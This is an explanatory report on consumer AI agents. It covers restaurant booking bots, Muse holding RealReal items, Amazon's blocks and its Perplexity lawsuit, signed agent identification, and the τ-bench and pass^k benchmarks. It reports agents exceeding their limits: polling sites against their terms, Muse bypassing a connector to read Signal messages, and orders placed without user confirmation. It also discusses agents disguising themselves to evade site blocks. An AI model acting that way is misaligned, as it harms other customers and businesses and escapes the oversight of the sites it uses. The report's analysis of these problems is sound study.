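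Resy's enforcement measures are clearer. In a joint statement with Tock, another booking service, Resy lists deactivating rogue accounts, cancelling suspicious reservations and blocking bot traffic. The statement was about resellers, but these measures would work the same way against a personal agent. Under its *Terms of Use*, Tock can terminate every account belonging to a user who breaks the terms, and can then cancel their bookings. If an agent breaks the terms while searching for a table, its user could therefore lose the bookings they already have. Resy has been bringing Tock's restaurants onto its own platform, so more diners may come to depend on a single account.

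A published limit would be more useful to honest users than a general ban. If Resy allowed one check every ten minutes, 1,000 agents would make fewer than two requests a second. But users who kept to the limit would usually lose the best tables to users who ignored it, so Resy would have to enforce the limit.

That may be harder with personal agents than with resellers' bots. Em Pak, a manager at the New York bar Double Chicken Please, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that bot bookings often came with jumbled email addresses, disconnected phone numbers or invalid credit cards. Even then, the bar was often unsure and didn't want to cancel a real guest's booking. A personal agent normally uses a real person's name, phone number and card, so its bookings show none of these signs. The timing of its requests is a better clue, since a person wouldn't check every 18 seconds through the night. But an agent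 could easily vary its timing.

When a personal agent books with its user's real details, the restaurant has the advantage that it can usually charge that user. One Instinct user had to pay $200. Double Chicken Please, by contrast, couldn't collect its $20 cancellation fee from an invalid card.

### What restaurants report

Restaurants complain more about the bookings that agents make than about the load on Resy's servers. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told the food site Grub Street that guests cancel AI bookings more often than any others, and that these bookings contain the most mistakes. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, quotes her and gives the example of an agent booking a table for five for a party of two. When restaurants try to charge a cancellation fee, some customers reply with several pages of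 legal-sounding argument, presumably written by a chatbot.

Agents could plausibly cause more cancellations. A person who has spent twenty minutes finding a table has probably decided to go, but someone whose agent found it may not have. An agent can also book tables at three restaurants in a few minutes and leave the user to choose. When an agent books a table for five instead of two, leaving three seats empty, it could have made a mistake. It could also have done so deliberately, if it was told to get any table it could and found nothing for two.

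Signorelli gave no figures, though, and a restaurant often can't tell which bookings an agent made. Staff are more likely to suspect an agent when a booking looks odd, and they assume a person made the agent bookings that are correct. That would make AI bookings look worse than they are, even if agents and people made mistakes equally often. A booking service could check this by comparing cancellation rates for bookings made through its official AI links with those for bookings made through its own app. The comparison would leave out agents that use the website like a person, which may be the least reliable.

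Tables that disappear within seconds are even weaker evidence. Barmann tried to book at Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon on a Monday, just as OpenTable released the tables. Every attempt failed, and within about 90 seconds a whole month of tables was gone. He found it hard to believe that only people had booked them. Customers had similar suspicions about a one-night pizza event at A16, another San Francisco restaurant. One said that everything was gone within two seconds.

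They may be right, but a crowd of people could also fill the bookings in 90 seconds. If the restaurant released 1,000 bookings for the month, about 11 people a second would have to finish booking, which is quite possible if a few thousand are waiting at noon for tables at a well-known restaurant. Only OpenTable has the records that could show how quickly each account moved from opening the page to booking.

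Resy has examined its own records, but mainly to find resellers. Its chief executive, Pablo Rivero, said in Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend* that reselling affected fewer than 2% of the restaurants on the platform, but affected those badly. He said a task force had halved the number of no-shows caused by bots. His example of obvious automation was 100 reservations made within two seconds, a far clearer sign than a month of tables selling out in 90 seconds.

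Other companies' figures suggest that agents were still making very few bookings in the autumn of 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* that Uber counted four rides booked by outside agents in one week, and that DoorDash and Airbnb also saw negligible activity. These are among the few measured numbers available, but they probably miss agents that use a customer's ordinary logged-in session. They are also a poor measure of polling because they count completed transactions, so an agent that checks Resy 4,800 times in a day and finds no table would not appear in them.

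### Agents that telephone

AI agents have also begun to phone restaurants in Britain. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11 each morning. He recently took a call from a very realistic voice that sounded slightly off to him. When he asked whether it was a bot, it replied that it was "an AI booking process", and he told it never to call again.

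Many headlines connected the call with Muse, which Meta had launched in Britain on November 24, four days before the *Guardian* report. Kowalski (2026), in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch*, notes that nobody has confirmed that the caller was Muse. The caller admitted to being an AI system, but Instinct also rings restaurants, so the admission doesn't establish whose system it was. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) adds that nobody has published comprehensive figures on the disruption to British restaurants.

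A web server can answer a page request in a fraction of a second, while a phone call occupies an employee who might otherwise be serving guests. Kowalski reports that, according to Meta's help page, Muse can make up to 20 calls a day. That limit may be sensible for a user with several errands, but it does little to protect a popular restaurant. If 30 people each had Muse call the same restaurant once a day, and each call took two minutes, the staff would spend an hour a day on these calls, even though every user would be well under the limit.

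Restaurant staff can't always expect to find out so easily that an AI system is calling. Constantin reports that since August 2, 2026, European Union rules have required such systems to say that they are not human. Britain is outside the EU, and Strauss learned that his caller was an AI only because he asked. An announcement at the start of the call would let a busy restaurant hang up at once, but the diner might then not get a table.

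Some owners are responding by relying more on the phone, although agents can make calls too. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and two other London restaurants, told the *Guardian* that diners will find it much easier to get a prime table from him by ringing up. Strauss would get rid of online booking if he could. Phone booking lets staff question the caller and rules out checking for a table every 18 seconds. Kimberley Coke, a concierge who books tables for celebrities, called the swarm of bots terrifying, but she has a commercial interest because she earns her living from the access that agents are meant to give everyone.

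### Official links

Booking services don't object to AI as such. OpenTable has an official ChatGPT integration that reportedly seated 190,000 diners in September 2026, and OpenTable is also one of Muse's partners in Britain. *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026) describes how ChatGPT can find open tables, book them and join a waiting list on Yelp.

Resy has its own connectors for ChatGPT and Claude. In ChatGPT, Resy shows the available times under each suggested restaurant in the United States, and the diner picks one, enters their details and confirms. In Claude, diners can see which tables are free, but Resy sends them to its own site or app to book, or to set a Notify alert if the restaurant is full. Resy welcomes AI systems that use its connectors but bans agents that operate its website as a customer would.

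These connectors should prevent some of the errors that restaurants complain about. An agent that reads a structured list of tables is less likely to misread the date than one that works from a screenshot, and the diner can notice a wrong party size before confirming the booking. A connector also lets the service identify the agent and limit how often it sends requests, so Resy could slow down one company's agents without suspending their users.

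A connector doesn't stop an agent from polling, because the agent can also query the connector every 18 seconds. The service has to limit requests or offer something better, such as an alert when a table comes free, so that nobody has to keep checking. But if the service alerts everyone at once, diners race to book, and an agent that reads the alert will usually book before a person who is busy with something else.

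Connectors also don't increase the number of tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib, so a diner who learns through ChatGPT that the restaurant is full has the same reason as before to have an agent watch the website. Faisal reports that Muse uses a company's website when there is no connector. Agents may also do this when a connector exists but can't get users what they asked for, just as Muse bypassed Meta's connector tool to read Signal messages.

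The figure of 190,000 diners shows that people like to book this way, but not that polling has fallen. Most of them probably wanted an ordinary table that was free when they asked. The Tom's Guide reviewer who wrote *I use ChatGPT to do all of my restaurant bookings* had similar needs. He used ChatGPT's agent to find places with a free table that suited everyone's diet and budget, and says it saves him a lot of time. Such bookings put little load on anyone. Judging whether they also suit restaurants would require OpenTable to publish how many of the bookings ended in a cancellation or a no-show.

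### New York's law on reservations

New York passed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act in 2024, and it took effect on February 17, 2025. Weiss (2025), in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*, explains that the Act prohibits listing or selling reservations on a website or app without a written agreement with the restaurant, but doesn't prohibit selling or reselling a reservation in itself. Restaurants and the booking sites they authorise can still charge for tables.

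The law, as Weiss describes it, concerns trade in reservations. Someone who has an agent book a table for their own dinner is probably not breaking it, because they aren't listing or selling the table. Under that law, it also wouldn't matter whether the agent had checked Resy twice or 4,800 times, but Bahr-de Stefano's problem was with Resy's rules.

The legal position of the agent's maker is less certain. An app that advertised tables at particular restaurants and charged for each one would look much like the businesses New York wanted to stop, even if it looked for a table only after a customer asked. A general assistant such as Instinct doesn't offer a stock of tables, and users who pay for it are paying for help with many errands, so a court could reasonably conclude that it sells assistance rather than reservations. That argument gets weaker the more a company advertises its ability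 to get people into fully booked restaurants. Jackson raises the same question about AI reservation apps, and no court appears to have answered it.

The National Restaurant Association (2025) listed California, Florida, Illinois, Hawaii, Louisiana and Nevada among the other states with similar bills that year. A law against resale would not restrict polling by personal agents in those states either, unless it also covered automated access.

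### The case for the diner's own agent

Diners who use agents can reply that resellers were using software to take tables long before they were. In 2024 The Independent described people paying nearly $1,000 for a table for two at 4 Charles Prime Rib, the restaurant that Bahr-de Stefano's agent was watching. A booking on Appointment Trader, a reservation marketplace, more typically cost $80 to $100, and over $200 at peak times in New York, before the site stopped trading there. A diner who refreshes the page by hand has little chance against resellers' software, so an agent may be the only way to get a table at the normal price.

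A personal agent also seems less harmful than a reseller's bot, because it tries to book one table for someone who intends to eat there, while a reseller takes tables it may never sell and that may stay empty. If enough diners had agents, resellers would lose their speed advantage and probably much of their income. Jonas Frey, who founded Appointment Trader, argues that there are more diners than places and that a market price allocates tables efficiently, according to Fox Business. Most diners would presumably prefer a system in which money didn't decide who gets a table.

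Money still plays some part in getting a table when diners use agents. Jackson suspects that polling at Bahr-de Stefano's rate requires a premium subscription, so the advantage may pass from people who can pay a reseller to people who can pay an AI company. Anyone still looking by hand would be worse off than before, because they would be behind both resellers' bots and diners' agents. If Signorelli is right about cancellations, diners' agents also don't reliably book tables for people who intend to eat there.

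The argument is strongest for the small share of restaurants where resellers are active. At an ordinary restaurant, an agent that checks twice a day will usually do as well as one that checks every 18 seconds.

For the most popular restaurants, a draw would address the diners' complaint better than faster agents. Diners would enter their names over a day or two, and the booking service would pick the winners at random. An agent could enter for its user but would gain nothing by checking again. The service would have to stop people from entering under several names, perhaps by asking for identification at the door. At least one restaurateur interviewed in Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* already does this, and also limits how many bookings a guest can hold in a given period. A draw would be less useful for a table that comes free an hour before dinner,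 because somebody has to take it quickly or it stays empty. The service could instead offer that table to one person on a waiting list at a time, giving each a few minutes to accept.

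## Goods held at The RealReal and agents barred from Amazon

In October 2026 Mia Sato, a reporter for the technology site The Verge, had Muse keep ten luxury items on hold at The RealReal for hours without buying any. The RealReal resells designer goods, mostly one of a kind. An agent that repeatedly checks Resy mainly uses server time, but Muse kept other customers from buying the items.

When a shopper puts an item in their cart at The RealReal, the site places a 20-minute hold on it so that no one else can buy it. According to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026), Sato told Muse to add the ten newest listings from a brand she chose, and to add them again whenever the holds expired. Muse did this for much of the day, with short gaps, until she ended the test.

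The evidence for the main events is good, because Sato ran the test herself and the shop later tightened its defences. It is less clear how much Muse did unprompted. According to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026), Sato "repeated the request" after each hold expired. If she had to do that, Muse only saved her some clicking. Radar Digital's more detailed account suggests that a single instruction covered the whole day.

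### What the holds add up to

Holds of 20 minutes make three an hour. Keeping one item off sale for six hours takes 18 holds, and keeping ten items off sale takes 180. (Six hours is an illustration, since neither account gives the exact duration.)

Other shoppers have only a small chance of finding an item available between holds. If Muse took a minute to put an item back in the cart, the item would be on sale for one minute in every 21, or about 17 minutes in six hours. A shopper who looked once at a random moment would have about a 5% chance of finding it available.

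A person could do the same by hand, but would have to come back every 20 minutes and add ten items each time. According to The RealReal's rules, the time limit is meant to prevent indefinite reservations. It probably worked well enough when renewing a hold was tedious, but an agent can renew holds without that tedium.

Security specialists call this denial of inventory, in which someone repeatedly reserves goods without paying so that other customers can't buy them. The name follows "denial of service", in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that it can't answer its real visitors. Denial of inventory needs far fewer requests. Thirty holds an hour were enough to keep ten items from every other shopper, while Bahr-de Stefano's agent made about 200 requests an hour on Resy without reserving anything.

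Muse correctly followed a deliberate instruction, using a feature available to any customer. But a user could cause the same harm without meaning to. Someone undecided about a handbag might ask an agent to keep it in the cart until they have spoken to their sister that evening. If a thousand customers did this, they would take a thousand items off sale, most of them without thinking of the other shoppers. Sato's test doesn't show that anyone gave up on a purchase.

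### The replies from Meta and The RealReal

Meta told The Verge that users can intervene in what Muse does, and that it designed Muse to ask for authorisation before buying anything. Neither safeguard protected other customers in this case, because Sato did not want to intervene and Muse never reached a purchase. Meta could limit how often Muse renews a hold, just as it limits Muse to 20 phone calls a day.

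Luke Friang, The RealReal's chief technology officer, initially said the company intended to keep letting outside agents browse, log in to accounts and use the marketplace, while maintaining its protections against harmful automation. Within days, the company became stricter. Yildirim (2026), in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*, reports that The RealReal will make it harder for shopping agents to log in, add items to carts and check out.

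That response also affects people who use agents to buy things. A narrower rule would let each account hold a given item only once a day. Sato's ten items would then have gone back on sale after 20 minutes, and The RealReal would not have needed to work out whether she or Muse had clicked. The rule would inconvenience a few buyers who need more than 20 minutes to pay. Someone with many accounts could still get around it, but it would stop the undecided handbag buyer, who has only one.

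### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon had blocked Muse a month before Sato's test. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block on the night of September 20, twelve days after Muse's launch. Amazon had first asked Meta, without success, to remove its store from Muse.

*Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026) quotes the reasons Amazon gave Bishop for blocking Muse. Amazon said that Meta had not told it Muse would use its store, that Muse doesn't identify itself when it browses, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, which could create privacy and security risks. Customers who tried to shop through Muse saw a pop-up saying that they had agreed to Amazon's Conditions of Use and that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated them.

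The complaint about identification is easy to accept, because a site that can't tell agents from people can't apply different rules to them.

The complaint about credentials is harder to judge. Meta's assurance that Muse doesn't see saved passwords covers only the model. Meta's computers must still handle the password or session cookie on the way to Amazon, so both companies could be right. Amazon also used the word "appears", which suggests that it was inferring how Meta handles credentials without seeing Meta's systems.

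Meta responded by making agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others that let Muse shop on their sites, according to a report in The Verge reproduced in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, and by mid-October users of OpenAI's dots, Instinct and xAI's Grok were already reporting that they couldn't use Amazon.

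Gruber thinks it's normal for a company to shut unauthorised software out of its store, and he suspects that Meta does the same on Instagram and Facebook. But he adds that if he hired a human assistant to buy things on Amazon, Amazon wouldn't stop the assistant and seemingly couldn't.

The comparison works well for a single order but less well when a company sends the same assistant to the same shop for millions of customers. One fault can then affect all of them, and the company can collect data on everything they buy.

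### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon had already sued Perplexity over the same question on November 4, 2025. About a year earlier, it had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in its store, and Perplexity agreed but started again with the Comet browser, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

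| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | Amazon sues in federal court in San Francisco |
| March 9, 2026 | The district court grants a preliminary injunction against Perplexity |
| By April 2, 2026 | A court suspends the injunction during the appeal |
| August 4, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancels the injunction |
| September 10, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit rejects a further attempt by Amazon |
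| September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint in the district court |

A preliminary injunction is an order that applies while a case is under way. To get one, Amazon had to show that it would probably win. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, obtains information from it and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

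Perplexity argued that a user may delegate access, which Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* describes as the claim that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity added in its appeal that an agent sent to shop at Amazon behaves no differently from a person visiting with a browser. Amazon replied that delivery and travel intermediaries identify themselves, and that an agent should do the same and accept the site's decision.

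The district court sided with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if its users had given permission. On this view, customers can share their own accounts, but only Amazon can decide who uses its computers.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but it didn't settle whether a customer can delegate access over a shop's objection. It asked first who was accessing Amazon's computers:

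1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Comet's agent is a tool, so it can't be the one who does so.
2. To access a computer is to enter it. Comet runs on the user's machine, and the user's browser requests every page from Amazon.
3. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that browser and send back instructions. They never contact Amazon directly.
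4. **The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon**, with the tool's help, and Perplexity probably didn't break either law.

The judges compared Comet's agent with two earlier cases. Power Ventures was liable after it caused messages to be sent through Facebook. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, which didn't count as access. Comet's agent does more than the extension did, but neither developer's servers contacted the site, and the judges treated this as decisive, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

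The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI browser. Amazon had argued that the agent might not choose the best price or product, but the court found this evidence of harm weak and abstract. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns didn't convince the judges either. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

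The judges estimated who would probably win on the evidence so far and sent the case back to the district court, so it isn't over. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about whether those servers contact Amazon, the third step above is in doubt, and so is the fourth, which depends on it. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation yet.

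### What the ruling leaves open

Muse may not benefit from the ruling. It runs in Meta's cloud, according to Axios, so Meta's servers request the page when a user asks Muse to buy something on Amazon. Cooley warns that agents face greater risk under these laws if they don't relay their traffic through the user's computer. Meta could still argue that it acts only on a user's instructions, but it couldn't argue, as Perplexity did, that its servers don't connect to Amazon.

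This gives developers a legal reason to run agents on users' own machines, which may not be safer for users who are already signed in to their accounts there.

The decision also makes the user the responsible party, at least under the hacking laws. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling, but Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on the same page what it means for Perplexity's users. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon's pop-up for Muse users is based on those terms. A customer could therefore still lose an account even if the agent's maker wins in court.

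Amazon may also have better claims under other laws. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the hacking law against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn later won a claim under its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open against Perplexity.

Civil liberties groups are mostly concerned with how broadly the hacking law applies. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. One can agree with them that shopping with an agent isn't hacking and still think a shop may refuse to serve the agent.

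### Which sites let agents in

Other companies took positions on AI shopping agents in the autumn of 2026, often without waiting for the courts. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) contrasts Amazon with Shopify, which welcomed Muse and whose software runs many independent online shops. The table combines The Verge's October survey with Yildirim's list and later reports.

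| Company | Treatment of outside agents |
|---|---|
| Tapestry (owner of Coach and Kate Spade), Kohl's | Agents may not complete purchases |
| Chewy, Neiman Marcus | Block some agents |
| Target | Muse could open some pages and met blocks at other times |
| eBay | Forbids orders without human review, and has restricted browsing |
| Delta Air Lines | Agents may not buy tickets |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licence |
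| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Let Muse shop under agreements with Meta |
| Shopify | Has opened its network of shops to agents |

Most of these entries rest on what the companies told reporters. Users have also complained that agents can't use Adidas, Cars.com or Amtrak, but these complaints are weaker evidence of a ban. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) points out that some sites block agents on purpose, while others mistake them for scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. The user sees much the same failure in both cases.

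Retailers appear to be responding to real demand, based on Meta's figures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that shopping was by far the most common use of Muse and that more than a quarter of its users make an average purchase of more than $200.

These figures, like Uber's count of rides booked by agents, don't measure the load on a website. A retailer would learn more by comparing how many pages agents and people load per order and how often each group abandons a cart, but it can only do that if it knows which visitors are agents.

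### How blocking makes agents less reliable

An agent can do an errand well for weeks and then fail because a site has changed its policy. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a reader of The Verge who had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay, with links, prices and shipping details. After several weeks, Muse could no longer get anything from the site. Radochia's search for old electronics depended on the same access.

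Muse was right to tell the watch collector that eBay had blocked it. When The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. That is riskier than reporting the failure, because a copied listing may be out of date and a buyer who pays through an unfamiliar site may not get the protection they expect from eBay. Muse's access to eBay was still inconsistent on November 12, and eBay declined to say whether it had introduced new limits.

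A block can also distort an answer without causing a visible failure. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest kettle and the agent can read only four of five shops. It reads those four correctly and reports $38, but the fifth sells the same kettle for $31. The agent should name the shop it couldn't check so the user can quickly look there.

Partial blocks are the hardest to deal with. If a site's defences interrupt 2% of page loads at random and a purchase takes 30 loads, the agent finishes without interruption only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). A benchmark run on a copy of the site without defences would not include these interruptions. An interruption on a search page only wastes time, but one just after the agent has clicked to pay could lead to a double booking like Muse's.

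Agents then have a reason to disguise themselves by slowing their clicks or using a home internet address. The site responds with stricter tests, some of which will also stop human customers.

### Signed identification

Software can identify itself to a website with a user-agent string, a line of text in a web request that names the program sending it. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise Comet's agent. Such a string would have proved little, because any program can put any name there.

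A digital signature is much harder to fake. It could work like this:

1. The agent's maker creates two linked keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. For each request, the maker's software uses the secret key to compute a signature covering the agent's name, the page and the time.
3. The site checks the signature against the published key. Only someone with the secret key could have produced it, and the time stops anyone from copying an old signature and using it later.
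4. **The site applies its rules for that agent**, which may differ from its rules for people and for unknown software.

An internet standard, HTTP Message Signatures, already defines how to sign a web request. Signing is harder to secure for agents that run on users' computers, because a user could extract a secret key stored there. The agent's maker could instead keep the key on its server and sign each request remotely.

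Connectors already let sites control what agents do, and signatures would give sites much of the same control on ordinary web pages. The RealReal could let Muse search and buy but allow it only one hold per item. Resy could limit an agent's checks instead of banning bots, and a retailer could require the customer to approve every order personally.

A signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not whether the user wanted the order, so a signed agent can still buy the wrong eggs. It also does nothing about software that visits without a signature, so sites would still need other defences against resellers.

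The larger difficulty is that identification makes an agent easier to ban. Perplexity had good reason to expect Amazon to use the string to block Comet, since Amazon had already said that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome. A site that bans every agent it recognises gives makers a reason to disguise theirs. Sites that want honest identification therefore have to treat signed agents better than disguised ones, for example by offering them a published limit.

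### Safety and money

The sites' safety reasons have some basis. Operator's egg order and Muse's hotel bookings show that agents place orders their users didn't want, and the shop or hotel then has to deal with the complaint. Sato showed that an agent can harm customers who have never used one. Tapestry and Kohl's bar agents only from completing purchases, which fits fairly well with a worry about mistaken orders.

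But Amazon also has a lot of money at stake. SiliconANGLE suggests Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue if agents do the shopping, because targeted advertising doesn't work when no person is looking at the products. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps retailers sell through AI systems, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door", not the back end of the internet.

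Amazon's own products weaken its complaint that nobody asked its permission. It offers a shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes "Buy for Me", an experimental agent in Amazon's app that buys from other retailers. Amazon objects to Meta's opt-out approach, in which agents may buy from a shop until the shop objects, but James (2026) observes in *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience* that Amazon has used such an approach itself.

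The breadth of Amazon's blocking also suggests a commercial motive. In November 2025 it began blocking ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for people using ChatGPT. Reading a public product page needs no password and places no order, so worries about stolen credentials or mistaken purchases can't explain that block, though a wish to limit copying or server load might. Amazon's safety concerns are probably genuine, but they would justify a much narrower restriction.

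A fair test of Amazon's safety concerns would be whether it admits an agent that signs its requests, leaves passwords with the customer and gets approval for each order. Amazon has signalled that it is open to working with outside agents in future. Accepting such an agent only in return for a share of the sale would be a legitimate business decision, but it would have little to do with safety. Yelp is more candid about its commercial motive, since paying for a data licence doesn't make an agent any less likely to book the wrong table.

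Banks have a better case than shops for keeping agents out, because a shop can usually take back a handbag, but money an agent sends to the wrong account may be gone within minutes. Yildirim reports that many banks are moving to block outside agents for fear of unauthorised purchases. Banks have commercial interests too, but their caution would make sense even if they had no advertising to sell or assistant of their own.

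## Benchmarks that repeat tasks and use live websites

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail most of its tasks, because each task takes many steps. If a task has 20 steps and the agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With a 99% chance per step, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time.

### How errors build on each other

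In practice, steps are not independent, partly because errors cluster on awkward websites. Suppose the agent makes no errors on half of its 20-step errands and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but it now completes 56% of its errands ((1 + 0.9²⁰) ÷ 2). Users whose errands involve an awkward website see only 12% of them succeed.

One error also tends to cause others. An agent that misreads a date goes on to search, choose and pay for the wrong day. The errand has already failed, so the later errors don't lower the success rate, but they make the failure more expensive. Sierra, which makes customer service agents, found in its tests of voice agents that once an agent misheard a caller's name or email address, everything after that failed.

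If an agent catches and repairs four in five of its errors, a step that succeeds 95% of the time in effect succeeds 99% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8), and the success rate for the errand rises from 36% to 82%. The agent can take a wrong item out of a basket, but it can't take back a payment, so it has to find its mistakes before it pays. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) describes one way to do this, by turning people's successful runs into written instructions that tell the agent to recheck search filters and booking conditions just before the final submission.

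Retrying doesn't always fix a failure. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the browser actions that agents took on live websites. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median successful run took 64 actions and the median failed run took 120. In many failed runs, the agent kept retrying at an anti-bot page or a final form. A mistaken correction can also do new harm, as Muse's second hotel booking probably did.

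Partial credit can hide an agent's failures. In *UniClawBench* (2026), a July comparison of ten models, most passed many intermediate checkpoints but then failed the task. Even the best model completed fewer than half of the tasks. The paper attributes the failures to errors that the agents could not recover from in long chains of actions.

### Measuring success several times in a row

Someone who has an agent order groceries every week needs it to succeed every week. Pass^k measures this kind of reliability. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks in a test. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programmers, who can test ten attempts and keep the one that works, but not grocery shoppers, who don't want to place the same order repeatedly to get it right once.

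Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row, is 43% (0.9⁸). If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is 58% ((1 + 0.8⁸) ÷ 2). An agent that always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the other has a pass^8 of 90%. This agent's failures are also the easiest to work around, because users soon learn which task to do themselves.

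To estimate pass^k, a researcher runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and computes

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

for each task before averaging. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, there are 45 possible groups of eight. Only nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate for that task is 20%.

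This is lower than the agent's true pass^8, which may be 43%, but on other tasks the same agent will by luck succeed in all ten runs and score 100%, so the estimate is correct on average. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would overestimate pass^8 on average. With one run per task, for instance, the observed rate is always 0 or 1, and the eighth power changes neither, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to have a pass^8 of 90%. The formula avoids this by requiring at least k runs.

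When researchers repeat a task often enough, agents commonly succeed on some runs and fail on others. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs of each of 200 customer service tasks with three models. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 tasks had such mixed results. This doesn't show that agents are erratic on half of all tasks, because one failure in 50 runs is enough for a task to count as mixed, and the researchers had screened the tasks beforehand with one of the models.

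### τ-bench and the company's side of a refund

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the pass^k metric in *τ-bench*. They did the work at Sierra, before Noah Shinn founded Instinct.

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent works for the shop or airline, which gives it a written policy and software tools for looking up and changing records. It has to cancel orders, rebook flights and issue refunds, and sometimes refuse to.

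In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent must return only the water bottle and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

Software grades each run by comparing the shop's database at the end with the only correct final state. An agent that returns the wrong item or makes an extra cancellation fails, however well the conversation went. But an agent that makes the right return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, can still pass. Operator made the same kind of mistake when it bought eggs without the user's confirmation.

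In early results, which are now outdated, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. Yao and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign of fragility. But if all the tasks had been equally hard, an average of 61% would have given a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

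A consumer agent would act for the customer in these conversations. It usually has no policy document setting out the refund due, it often has to use a website instead of purpose-built tools, and the company may not want to pay. A high score on τ-bench shows that a model can follow rules and change the right record, which a consumer agent also needs to do, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent could get an $80 refund from a reluctant shop.

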